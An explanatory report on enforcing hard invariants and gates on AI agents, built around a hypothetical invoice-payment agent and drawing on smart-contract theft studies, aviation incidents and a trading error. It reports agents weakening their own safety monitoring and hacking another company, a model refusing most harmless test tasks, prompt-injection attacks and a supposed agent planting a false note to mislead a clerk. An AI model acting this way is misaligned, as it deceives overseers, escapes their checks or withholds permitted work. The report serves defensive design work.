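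The claim needs care outside aviation. Verification rarely fails in aviation because the industry spends a great deal on code reviews, analysis and testing, and a company that writes its gate in an afternoon has not done that work. Even in aviation, a programming error disabled one of the safeguards in the A340 incident. Still, the claim suggests that a company with a simple gate should concentrate on validation. The payment gate's daily limit worked exactly as written when £98,000 left the company in four minutes around midnight, so verification would have passed it. Validation would have required somebody to ask whether a daily limit was the right rule.

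### Rules that suit almost any policy

Some invariants need very little knowledge of how the policy makes its decisions. The table gives an example of each for the payment system.

| Kind of invariant | Rule for the payment gate | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved quantity | Payments for an order never exceed the goods received times the agreed price | Paying £4,000 for a £400 delivery |
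| Rate or total | Less than £50,000 leaves the company between staff reviews | A large loss before anyone notices |
| Authority | The agent cannot edit the list of confirmed accounts | An agent that approves its own payee |
| Physical bound | The company never pays for more pallets at once than its warehouse can hold | Invoices for goods that cannot exist |
| Reversibility | The first payment to any account stays cancellable for two working days | Money that nobody can recover |

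The limit on totals shows how much the wording matters. A rolling 24-hour limit of £50,000 would close the midnight gap. But if the staff leave at 6 p.m. on a Friday and return at 9 a.m. on the Tuesday after a bank holiday, the agent has 87 hours. It could pay out just under £50,000 four times, slightly more than a day apart, for a loss of nearly £200,000. Limiting the total paid since the last staff review caps the loss at £50,000 however long the staff are away, provided that the agent cannot mark its own payments as reviewed.

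Engineers can choose the figure using a method from nuclear safety that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. Designers cannot list every possible flood, so they define the largest credible one and protect against that. The company might likewise ask how much a fraudster with full control of the agent could take in one long weekend, and whether the company would survive the loss. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that for AI it may be hard to find a set of worst cases that covers enough.

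These rules still depend on good records. The conserved quantity works only if someone in the warehouse, and not the agent, records what arrived.

### Invariants against real thieves

The best evidence on how much simple rules catch comes from smart contracts, programs that hold and move digital money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). A contract can check an invariant during each transaction. If the check fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the fallback is to do nothing. The code is normally public, so thieves can study the rules before they attack. Past thefts remain on the ledger, and researchers can test whether a rule would have stopped them.

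In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 27 attacks that together cost more than $2 billion. They also collected 2,181 rules from 63 security audits and found that 38% fitted eight general categories, such as access control and limits on money flow. About half were specific to one project, so the general categories are only a starting point.

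They made 23 templates from these categories. For each of 42 victim contracts, their software filled in the templates' numbers using the earliest 70% of the contract's transactions. They tested the resulting rules on the remaining 30% and on the attack. They also worked out by hand whether a thief who knew about a rule could have changed the attack to get round it.

| Rule | Attacks blocked, of 27 | Still fully blocked if the attacker knows the rule | Legitimate transactions refused |
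|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the computing fee supplied to a call | 18 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Cap on values that determine a transfer | 18 | 12 | 1.6% |
| Cap on the amount withdrawn | 17 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Cap on the computing fee used | 15 | 15 | 2.6% |
| Only users' own accounts may call, not programs | 15 | 15 | 0.2% |
| Time lock on repeated use | 11 | 10 | 0% |
| Price must stay near its past range | 5 | 3 | 22.3% |

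A cap on the computing fee supplied to a call blocks as many past attacks as any other invariant, but it would be nearly useless once thieves knew about it. In 17 of the 18 attacks it blocks, they could supply a different amount and steal about as much as before. The ban on calls from programs blocks fewer attacks but is much harder to avoid, because the thieves needed a program to make the calls. For example, the investment service Harvest Finance lost $33.8 million to theft in 2020. In one transaction that took part of that money, a program borrowed a large sum, distorted a market price that Harvest relied on, deposited money at the false price and withdrew it at a profit. It did this three times. No program had called Harvest's withdrawal function before, so the ban would have stopped the theft without affecting any earlier user.

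Combining rules helped. One combination refused a transaction if a program made the call, if it used too much computing, or if a value that determined the transfer was too large. It blocked 23 attacks but refused 3.99% of legitimate transactions. Another refused all calls from programs, and refused other transactions only if they broke both the time lock and the cap on values. It blocked 20 attacks and refused only 0.28% of legitimate transactions.

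In all ten false alarms that Chen and colleagues sampled for the withdrawal cap, the honest user could have avoided the refusal by splitting the transaction into smaller ones. Thieves often could not do this, because many had borrowed money that they had to repay within the same transaction. Invoice fraudsters have no such restriction and can send ten invoices for £900 as easily as one for £9,000, so a cap on each payment protects the company much less than a cap on the total.

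### How far hindsight helps

Chen and colleagues tested general templates, while Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, tested whether people could write a specific rule for each attack once they knew how it had worked. Two researchers separately spent up to eight hours on each case. They succeeded for 28 attacks, which had caused $1.07 billion in losses, and failed for another 25. They attributed the failures to the time limit and their limited knowledge of the systems. All 28 rules blocked their attacks, but the researchers kept only rules that did, so it is more informative that they found rules for only about half the attacks, even with hindsight.

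Many of the rules fit on one line. The largest loss, about $900 million, came from a contract called BeautyChain that let a user send the same amount to several people. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and checked that the sender could afford the total. An attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵. The product, 2²⁵⁶, is one more than the largest number the contract could store, so it wrapped round to zero, and anybody can afford zero. The invariant is

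amount ≤ (2²⁵⁶ − 1) / number of recipients.

The check divides instead of multiplying, so it avoids the overflow that defeated the original check. In a replay of the contract's history, the rule would not have changed any earlier transaction.

Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 earlier transactions across all the contracts, and the rules changed the outcome of 1.4%. Some of these were attacks or improper uses, but the researchers classified each case and attributed nearly two-thirds to rules that were too strict for legitimate use.

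The overall rate also hides some very bad rules, because two busy contracts supplied 93% of the transactions. At the investment service Yearn, the new rule let only managers call a function that an automated assistant had been calling on a schedule, so it would have refused 88 of the 93 calls. The rule for Inverse Finance, a lender, kept a price within 10% of a reference value. Ordinary market movements would have triggered it often enough to change the outcome of 41 of 49 past transactions. A company that tests rules against its own past transactions should therefore count refusals separately for each rule and each kind of user.

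### Rules from data and language models

Writing rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to infer them from past behaviour or have language models propose them. Bobadilla and colleagues tested three tools on the 28 attacks they studied. InvCon and InvCon+, which derive rules from patterns in past transactions, produced none of the 28 human-written rules. FLAMES (2025), a language model trained on invariants from more than 500,000 contracts, produced two of them. One was the Inverse Finance rule, which would have disrupted most of that contract's ordinary use.

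This test counted only exact matches, so it missed different rules that would also have worked. Chen and colleagues tested whether InvCon+'s rules blocked attacks, and they stopped three of the 27. But the tool averaged 2,054 rules per contract, and enforcing all of them would have refused 73.55% of legitimate transactions. Chen and colleagues' own tool used about 12. A long list of plausible rules can be worse than a short one, because each rule adds its own false alarms.

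Other recent tools get their rules from different sources. SmartOracle (2025) looks for patterns across several transactions, PropertyGPT (2025) has GPT-4 write formal properties using retrieved examples, and Raven (2025) groups the conditions under which real transactions already fail. Bobadilla and colleagues did not test a general-purpose frontier model, which may do better than the small specialised ones.

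Rules inferred from data describe what was normal under the old policy, a weakness that better software won't remove. If the largest past payment was £12,400, a tool may propose that as the limit, but this figure has nothing to do with how much the company can afford to lose. The rule would also need changing as the business grew. A new function has no past data from which to infer rules.

A language model seems more useful earlier, when it can suggest harms that the staff have not considered. Somebody who knows the business should decide which of these matter. A model that gets the agent's task wrong may also get the hazards wrong, just as the tests it writes can repeat the mistakes in its code.

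### The price of a stricter rule

Tightening a rule usually stops more violations and refuses more safe actions. It is worth doing if

extra violations stopped × cost of each > extra false alarms × cost of each.

Suppose the company receives 100,000 invoices, of which 100 are fraudulent, and can choose between two sets of rules that perform like Chen and colleagues' two combinations. The stricter set stops 85 frauds and holds 3,986 honest invoices. The looser set stops 74 and holds 280. The stricter set stops 11 more frauds but raises 3,706 more false alarms. If each false alarm costs £20 of a clerk's time, the company pays about £6,700 for each extra fraud it stops, so the stricter set is worth using only if the average fraud costs more than that.

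The calculation assumes that the clerk stays equally careful under the stricter rules, which is doubtful because the gate then holds many more invoices. Only about one in 48 of those is fraudulent, compared with about one in five under the looser rules. If the clerk becomes less careful, the stricter rules could stop fewer frauds.

Designers can often avoid this trade-off by measuring something more informative. In the payment system, matching each invoice to a delivery record would probably separate fraud from honest business better than any adjustment to a cap.

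### Flight 903

False alarms do far more harm in a cockpit. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300 from Boston to Miami, levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. The crew believed the automatic throttle was holding their speed, but it was not engaged. The aircraft slowed, stalled, rolled steeply in both directions and fell more than 3,000 feet. During the fall, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds, and the pilots had only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

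The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains why. The computers that drove the displays also monitored the data they received. If the roll angle appeared to change by more than 40 degrees per second, they treated the data as unreliable, reset themselves and ran a test. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the computers removed accurate information.

The monitor did not cause the stall, but it made recovery harder. The NTSB (1997) gave the probable cause as the crew letting the speed fall and then using poor recovery technique. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified and that the fault lay in the choice of rule. A roll rate above 40 degrees per second almost certainly means faulty data in normal flight, but in a stall it may well be real. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but roll rate alone still could not distinguish faulty data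 from a real stall.

On Qantas flight 72, by contrast, a limit on how fast readings could change might have prevented the accident. The difference is that ignoring one of three sensor units leaves two others, whereas resetting the displays on flight 903 left the pilots without their main source of information. For flight 903, Littlewood and Rushby would have looked for a different design, such as checksums that detect corrupted data without judging whether the values are plausible. The NTSB recommended changing the software so that it would not reset during an upset. A milder response, such as keeping the figures on the screen with a warning beside them, would also have made a false alarm much less dangerous.

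A second protection on the same aircraft, which limited how far the rudder could move, also worked properly only in ordinary flying. The limit fell from 14.5° at 220 knots to 7° at 270 knots. Between 165 and 220 knots, the system could keep to its limits only if the speed changed by no more than about 2.4 knots per second (NTSB, 2022), and on flight 903 the speed changed much faster. Designers tend to set a gate's limits using data from normal operation, although the gate is most needed when operation is abnormal.

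### A $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of share index units instead of the box for value, which created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the firm's two UK regulators, describes what happened to the order.

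| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Order entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits at entry | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended while selling was under way | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits, which traders could not override, blocked the orders they covered, but the soft warnings failed. A single pop-up listed 711 messages, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" and then approved a second box that showed a total of about $196 billion. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it a further £33,880,000, according to its *Final Notice* (2024).

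In this case, choosing the right quantity to limit mattered more than setting a tight limit. The main hard limit was $2 billion per stock, and the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. The London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket, but the firm's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. That limit was nearly 70 times the intended sale, but it would still have stopped the entire order.

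The order triggered a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket. But some market data was missing that morning, so the software warned only that it could not find the total. Missing data also affected the one figure the trader checked. The system used −1 in place of the index price and displayed the value as −58 million, close to what the trader expected. A gate that cannot calculate the quantity it limits should refuse the action.

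### Overrides and misplaced trust

The trader's click was less careless than it looks, because the firm had accustomed its staff to dismissing these pop-ups. In an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader closed the same kind of pop-up and a hedging trade went wrong. That trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit the same year found that nobody was monitoring whether overrides were appropriate.

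Staff also changed the limits. The PRA found that traders on another system changed a maximum order size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. Another control suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move, and the firm raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when markets were volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 error, during which the control suspended only eight orders.

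Trusting a check too much can be as harmful as trusting it too little. In January 2021, staff asked engineers to turn off some controls because another system already performed them. When they did, a software bug also turned off the control on duplicate orders. Four months later, an algorithm generated more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The teams monitoring it received no alerts because the control that should have produced them was off. If an invariant never triggers, the policy may be behaving well or the gate may have stopped working. The only way to tell is to send the gate a forbidden action from time to time and check that it blocks it.

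In the payment system, the person making the payment should not be able to override some rules. If an override is necessary, a second person could approve it after reading one message with the total and the reason for the refusal. The company should also count how often each rule is overridden. If clerks override a rule 98% of the time, the rule needs better data or a different threshold. If it is left unchanged, clerks will learn to ignore the other rules too.

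### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend this approach from a few limits to mathematical guarantees about much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A *safety specification* defines which effects are unacceptable. A *world model* describes how the system and its surroundings behave. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

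The braking gate is a small version of the idea. Its specification is that the vehicle must not hit the wall, its world model is the equations of motion with a braking rate, and its verifier is the stopping-distance calculation. According to the proposal, a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the use require, and where possible it should err on the side of predicting too much danger.

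The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set up an associated programme, Safeguarded AI. Separately, some recent gates, including the filter tested on the X-62A, supply the same three parts for narrow tasks. Wan and colleagues' bound provides the kind of number the proposal requires, although it must still allow for mistakes in the design-time argument. For an agent that deals with people and organisations, the world model would have to predict what they do, which is far harder than predicting a braking distance.

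Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to safety plans that rely on testing and adjusting the model. They object that it explicitly covers only three of the eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps. They accept that the missing steps may be implicit, but want them made explicit.

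The proposal's definition supports the objection, because it requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification. If the people who write the specification overlook a harm, the model may omit it too, and nothing will require the verifier to check for it. A verifier could have correctly proved that Citigroup's system never let through an order of more than $2 billion for a single stock.

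Formal specifications have an advantage here because precise statements are easier to criticise than vague ones. The proposal also allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, so engineers can express doubt about which is right. This helps when they disagree about known harms, but to find harms that none of the specifications mention, they still need hazard analysis and people who know how the system will be used.

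## How are invariants enforced on language-model agents?

A language model produces only text, so to pay a supplier, the invoice agent's model writes a request in a fixed format, called a *tool call*. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and contacts the bank. Chris and Rich (2026) call this software the harness in *AI Invariants Part 1*, a guide for security staff. They recommend enforcing invariants there because the harness follows its program every time, while the model may respond differently to the same prompt.

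### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes paying £2,500 to Marlow Packaging for invoice 2207. The gate is a separate program between the harness and the bank, and only the gate has the bank password.

1. The gate saves an exact copy of the proposal, including the supplier, invoice number, account and amount. From then on it uses only this copy.
2. It looks up Marlow's confirmed account, the invoices already paid, the total paid since the last staff review and the warehouse's record of what arrived.
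3. It tests the proposal against the invariants.
4. If the proposal passes, the gate adds £2,500 to the running total and marks the invoice as pending.
5. It sends the saved copy to the bank.
6. When the bank confirms the payment, the gate marks the invoice as paid.

The agent supplies only the proposal. The gate must not rely on the agent's claim that a clerk has confirmed the account, that the total is still under the limit or that the finance director made the request. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, follows the same principle. Its monitor uses a trusted identifier for the user and keeps its own log of the tool, record and field that supplied each value. The monitor does not treat a model's statement about where a value came from as evidence, because a model that has read a forged letter may repeat the forger's claims.

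Independent facts are little use if the software compares them badly. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The payment gate avoids the accent problem by comparing account numbers instead of names.

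Step 4 has to come before the payment. Suppose the running total is £46,200 and the agent proposes two payments of £2,500 at the same time. Either one alone would bring the total to £48,700, under the £50,000 limit. If the gate checks both before recording either, it approves both, and the total reaches £51,200.

The connection to the bank may also fail after the bank pays but before the gate receives confirmation. If the gate recorded only confirmed payments, the agent could then pay the same invoice again. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, acknowledge this weakness in their own gate. They propose reconciling the gate's records with the outside system's, or giving each request a unique key so that the outside system can recognise a repeat.

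When the gate refuses a payment and leaves the invoice for the clerk, it also returns a short reason to the agent, so that the agent can move on to other invoices. The agent may instead correct a mistake and try again. Retries are harmless when the gate uses exact look-ups, but they add risk when it estimates.

### The reference monitor

In computer security, a *reference monitor* is a component that checks every attempt by an untrusted program to use a protected resource. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) write that it must check every relevant action, resist tampering, and be small and well specified enough for people to analyse. They stress that no rule format can guarantee the first two requirements, which depend on how the company installs the monitor.

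Keeping the bank password inside the gate meets the first requirement, provided that the agent has no other way to pay.

The second requirement means putting the gate where the agent has no permission to change it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. The relevant invariant is that an agent's credentials must never allow it to change the monitor, its rules or its alerts. Telling the agents to leave the monitor alone would protect it less, because they had interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

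ABC News also reports that earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face, without direction from a person. A different invariant applies in that case, which is that an agent may contact only the outside systems on an approved list. Network equipment that the agent cannot configure should enforce this rule.

The third requirement is a reason to keep the gate out of the harness. A harness manages prompts, conversation history and every tool the agent uses, and developers change it often. The payment gate needs only a few look-ups, some arithmetic and a connection to the bank.

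### What an approval has to cover

Suppose a clerk approves a held payment, and the agent then submits it with a different account number. The approval should no longer count, but a system that recorded only "invoice 2207 approved" would let the payment through.

Wu and colleagues specify how to turn an approval into an *execution grant*, a permission that works once and for one exact action. The grant is valid only for:

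- the action itself, with every detail fixed
- the original request and its limits
- the versions of the rules in force
- the evidence that supported the decision
- relevant circumstances, such as the account balance
- a stated period of time

If any of these changes, or the time runs out, the system needs a new decision.

In their example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 units of USDC, a digital currency, to a recipient called Alice. The agent turns this into a transfer of 7,500. The *root policy* sets a maximum of 10,000 and requires an approved recipient and sufficient funds. The *operational policy* lowers the maximum to 9,000 and requires approval from enough people. It can add restrictions but can't remove any of the root policy's. At Citigroup, a root limit would have stayed in place no matter how often traders changed their own order limits without approval.

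The system refuses an action if any required evidence is missing, expired, contradictory, unknown or otherwise invalid. An approval no longer applies if the agent later changes the recipient from Alice to Bob.

The system must also check the grant, mark it as used and make the transfer in one indivisible step. Wu and colleagues tested this by sending 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. Their program also gave the expected result in all 34 prepared decisions and 15 further checks. This shows that software can carry out the specification for one kind of transfer, but the test program was small, stored grants in memory and was far from a working payment system.

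A grant can be valid even when its evidence is false. If the clerk confirms an account by calling a fraudster's number, the grant will record a false confirmation.

### Fixed rules on tool calls

The simplest gates test each tool call against rules in a *policy language*, a small language for stating who may do what. For the payment gate, the main rule might be:

permit pay(s, i, a, x) only if a = confirmed(s), (s, i) is not in paid, and T + x < £50,000.

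Here, s is the supplier, i the invoice number, a the account, x the amount and T the total since the last staff review. Using the supplier and invoice number together lets two suppliers both have an invoice 1001.

Companies already use languages such as Amazon's Cedar and Open Policy Agent's Rego to control access to computer systems. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a reference monitor for agents whose rules can cover messages between agents as well as tool calls. FORGE uses Datalog, a logic language restricted so that every check is guaranteed to finish, which matters when an action can't proceed until it has been checked.

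Some rules depend on earlier actions. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may not upload a file copied from a confidential list of servers unless it has since rewritten the file. The gate can enforce this rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, because each call names the files involved. If the agent has a general command line, the gate receives only the text of a command and has to work out what it will do. A command that copies a file can be written in many ways, so the gate can enforce the rule only approximately. The invoice agent should therefore have a payment tool with four fields rather than a web browser logged in to the bank.

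*VIGIL* (2026) also checks rules over a whole sequence of tool calls. It turns each decision into a logical question and passes it to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all be true at the same time.

Fixed rules can make an agent safer without reducing the amount of useful work it does. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks on tool calls and database records improved both safety and task success. The benchmark judges an agent by the final state of a database, so a forbidden change makes the agent fail the task, and blocking that change can allow it to succeed.

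*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a less favourable result from testing several kinds of gate on invented proposals to change cloud systems. Its fixed rules rejected only 2.1% of the safe changes but approved 34.7% of the unsafe ones. These rules could read only the request and its labels. One rule blocked the deletion of a database table unless the request named a backup, but it could not check whether the backup worked. He and Yu decided which proposals were unsafe by applying fixed tests to the system's state, the proposed change and the evidence, then checking the results themselves. A gate with access to the same information might have caught many more unsafe changes. The 34.7% is therefore better evidence against relying on the request for facts than against using fixed rules.

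The checks take very little time to run. Tuan and Sanyal report that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit enforces its rules in less than a millisecond. Most of the effort goes into writing the rules and keeping the records those rules need.

### Tracking where data came from

An account number from the confirmed list and one from the text of an email look the same in a tool call. Some gates therefore record the source of each value and restrict its use. They mainly protect against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the agent will read.

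The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, CaMeL uses a *privileged* model that does not read untrusted documents and a *quarantined* model that reads them and extracts information. The privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the quarantined model can't use tools (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). A separate program carries out the plan, tracks the source of each value and checks a policy before every tool call.

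The invoice agent's plan might be to read the invoice, extract the amount and account, and pay. Hidden text in the invoice could make the quarantined model extract the wrong account, but could not add a step to the plan. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the confirmed list would then stop the payment.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard test, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Later results are less encouraging about that loss. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On average, prompt injections succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent included text from an untrusted source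 in its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. A new version sends instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

In a separate test on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The new version lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Most of the failures happened because CaMeL has to plan before it sees the data. If the invoice is actually a credit note and the plan has no step for credit notes, the agent can't add one.

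Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies on how the agents could use data, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. Adding policies would protect against altered account numbers too, but might block useful work more often. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's guarantees also depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

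Kravchenko and colleagues track data with labels, and concentrate on what the agent can do after a refusal. Each label has a set of people who may read the data, R, and a level of trust, t. When an agent has read two items, their labels combine:

(R₁, t₁) and (R₂, t₂) give (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

When an agent combines two items, it may share the result only with people allowed to read both, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted item. For example, if an invoice agent reads a confidential price comparison that only staff may see, and then an untrusted invoice that staff and the supplier, Marlow, may see, the combined label is "staff only, untrusted". The agent can no longer email Marlow, and if payments require trusted data, it can't pay anybody either. Reading more documents never loosens the label, so one invoice could prevent the agent from doing useful work for the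 rest of the day.

APPA therefore offers ways to continue. The agent can complete a missing earlier step, ask for approval of one exact call, or pass the data through a program that the company trusts to clean it. It can also send a temporary copy of itself to read the invoice. The copy returns a short form, with fields such as a supplier from a fixed list and an amount within a fixed range, and the system discards everything else the copy read. The form has no free-text fields, so hidden instructions can't reach the main agent. The instructions could still make the copy enter £4,000 instead of £400. Kravchenko and colleagues let the company decide whether to trust a value that merely has the right format. The payment gate's check against delivery records would catch this error.

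None of the attacks succeeded in 1,320 test runs with APPA. The agents completed 64–77% of tasks in one set of tests and 87–91% in the other. In the second set, agents with permissive controls completed slightly more tasks (90–92.5%), but 30–39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. When the researchers removed APPA's recovery plans from one model's agent, it still resisted every attack but completed only 35% of tasks.

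The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent runs would be. If we count each design once, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks like these is below about 7%. If all the runs were independent, that limit would be about 0.2%.

### Checks by other models

It is hard to write a fixed rule for whether a change is a sensible response to a problem. He and Yu give the example of an agent that tries to fix a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to change the firewall, and the command is valid, but the change is far too drastic for the problem.

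One design sends proposed changes to a panel of models with different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Two models review low-risk changes, four review medium-risk ones and seven review high-risk ones. The reviewers have read-only access. Each signed vote applies only to one exact proposal and one state of the system. Reviewers in critical roles can veto a change. A separate gate verifies the votes before it makes the change.

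| Gate | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one kind of model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about two unsafe changes in 600 trials. Median review times ranged from 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, and the panels used an average of 8,100 tokens (the units of text that models process) for low-risk changes and 82,700 for high-risk ones. He and Yu estimate that a high-risk review costs about two cents, which is cheap for a change to a company firewall but could add up for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions.

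The result for the panel using one kind of model suggests that extra reviewers add nothing unless they differ, though its reviewers were all small, fast models, and their weakness may explain part of the difference. Roles also mattered. When all the reviewers had general rather than specialist instructions, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and refused 15.1% of safe ones.

Models often make the same mistakes, so He and Yu also simulated a mixed panel whose members' errors were fully correlated. It approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. The reviewers also have to read the proposal and its supporting evidence, and hidden instructions in either could influence several votes at once, a weakness that fixed rules don't have.

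Chris and Rich argue that a classifier based on a language model can't be an invariant because its behaviour is not consistent. Consistency seems the wrong test, since a classifier that always gave the same answer could still be wrong. Their conclusion still holds, because nobody could list in advance the cases the classifier would miss. A panel of such classifiers can add refusals to those of the fixed rules, but should not be able to approve what the rules refuse.

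For the invoice agent, fixed rules can do most of the checking, because payments are exact and the company keeps the necessary records. Tracking data is more worthwhile if the agent also writes emails, because it could then leak confidential prices without making a payment. The panel could help sort the clerk's queue, where a wrong vote would delay an invoice but not release any money.

### Harm that breaks no rule

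Gates of this kind can stop actions but can't make the system take a good one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) explains that ordinary monitors enforce *safety properties*, which are rules that, if broken, are broken at a definite moment. "The company eventually pays every honest supplier" is not a safety property, because however long a supplier has waited, payment might still come tomorrow. *CaMeLoT* notes that CaMeL's policies can't naturally express such requirements, or others that concern a whole run. The company could set a deadline of 30 days and have the gate alert a clerk, but somebody would still have to pay the invoice.

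The paper also limits its claims about a "certified" gate. The certificates hold only if the tests in the rules are taken as correct or stated assumptions about probability are true, and they do not establish that the agent's actions are safe in general.

An agent can cause harm without taking any action itself if a person follows its bad advice. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI adviser in a chemical plant that correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling in a reactor but may still recommend a response that relies on a faulty flow sensor, breaks a procedure or comes too late.

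One approach treats advice as a proposed action. The adviser must state the action, the evidence, the checks already made, its own authority and how to reverse the action. The evaluation then tests whether the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the hazard is interpreted correctly, the action is permitted and its predicted physical effects are acceptable. It rejects advice that fails any of these tests, however good the advice is otherwise. Poor evidence can reduce the adviser's authority, but a request in the model's output can't increase it. Waiting, checking a sensor or calling a supervisor can all be correct answers.

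This could make some bad advice detectable, but it needs a detailed model of each plant. Misra and colleagues have built two, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column. A general adviser on business strategy would have no comparable model to check its advice against.

**Misleading text.** An agent can weaken the human fallback without altering the gate or breaking any payment rule. For example, it might add a note to a held invoice saying "Supplier confirmed the new account this morning" when nobody has spoken to the supplier. A busy clerk may believe the note and confirm the account, and the gate will then approve the payment. A rule could compare names and sums in the note with the company's records, but it could not recognise every misleading sentence.

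A series of actions can cause harm even if each one is permitted. The limit on total payments covers one kind of accumulated harm. But suppose the agent is also allowed to choose suppliers and always picks the cheapest. Each order may be reasonable, yet after a year the company could depend on a single supplier for all its packaging. A rule could limit any supplier's share of the orders, but only if someone had foreseen the problem.

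Bloomfield and Rushby add that an agent may cause harm by doing exactly what a malicious user asks. Checking whether the agent did its task correctly would not help in that case.

### Can external checks replace training?

These cases are the hardest test of Bloomfield and Rushby's view that external engineering should replace alignment. For complex outputs, they propose research into external checkers, including AI-based ones that differ from the systems they monitor and are "demonstrably more reliable". But an AI checker has to learn what counts as a misleading note, which is part of the alignment problem. Its task may be easier, since it only has to judge notes and needs no access to the bank. Even so, somebody has to train it well, and a company needs many examples that people have judged correctly to demonstrate its reliability.

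The argument for training the agent itself is that training shapes what it does where no rule applies. No list of rules will cover every false note the agent could write, so the company needs an agent that seldom writes one. Chris and Rich observe that people are unpredictable too, yet companies have managed to build invariants for them. The comparison also supports training, because a company that limits what its clerks can spend still tries to hire honest ones.

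In the prompt-injection tests without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of attempts against GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 against the newer GPT-5.5. This suggests that models can become much more resistant without an external gate, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result may reflect the particular attacks in the test. In a large study where attackers adapted to their targets, some attacks succeeded against every leading model.

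Caution inside a model can also cause false alarms. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same test, before the researchers added any attacks. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with hacking, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary work. A company can read and correct a fixed rule that blocks too much, but it may have to guess why a model refuses too often.

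The disagreement is smaller than the call to stop aligning models suggests, because in the same paper Bloomfield and Rushby describe improving models through internal tuning as "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. Their case against relying on training is strongest for harms that a company can state as a limit, such as losing £50,000 between staff reviews, and much weaker for the false note to the clerk, which the payment rules don't protect against. The company can rely less on the agent's honesty there by showing the clerk the gate's own record of who confirmed the account, and when, before the agent's explanation.
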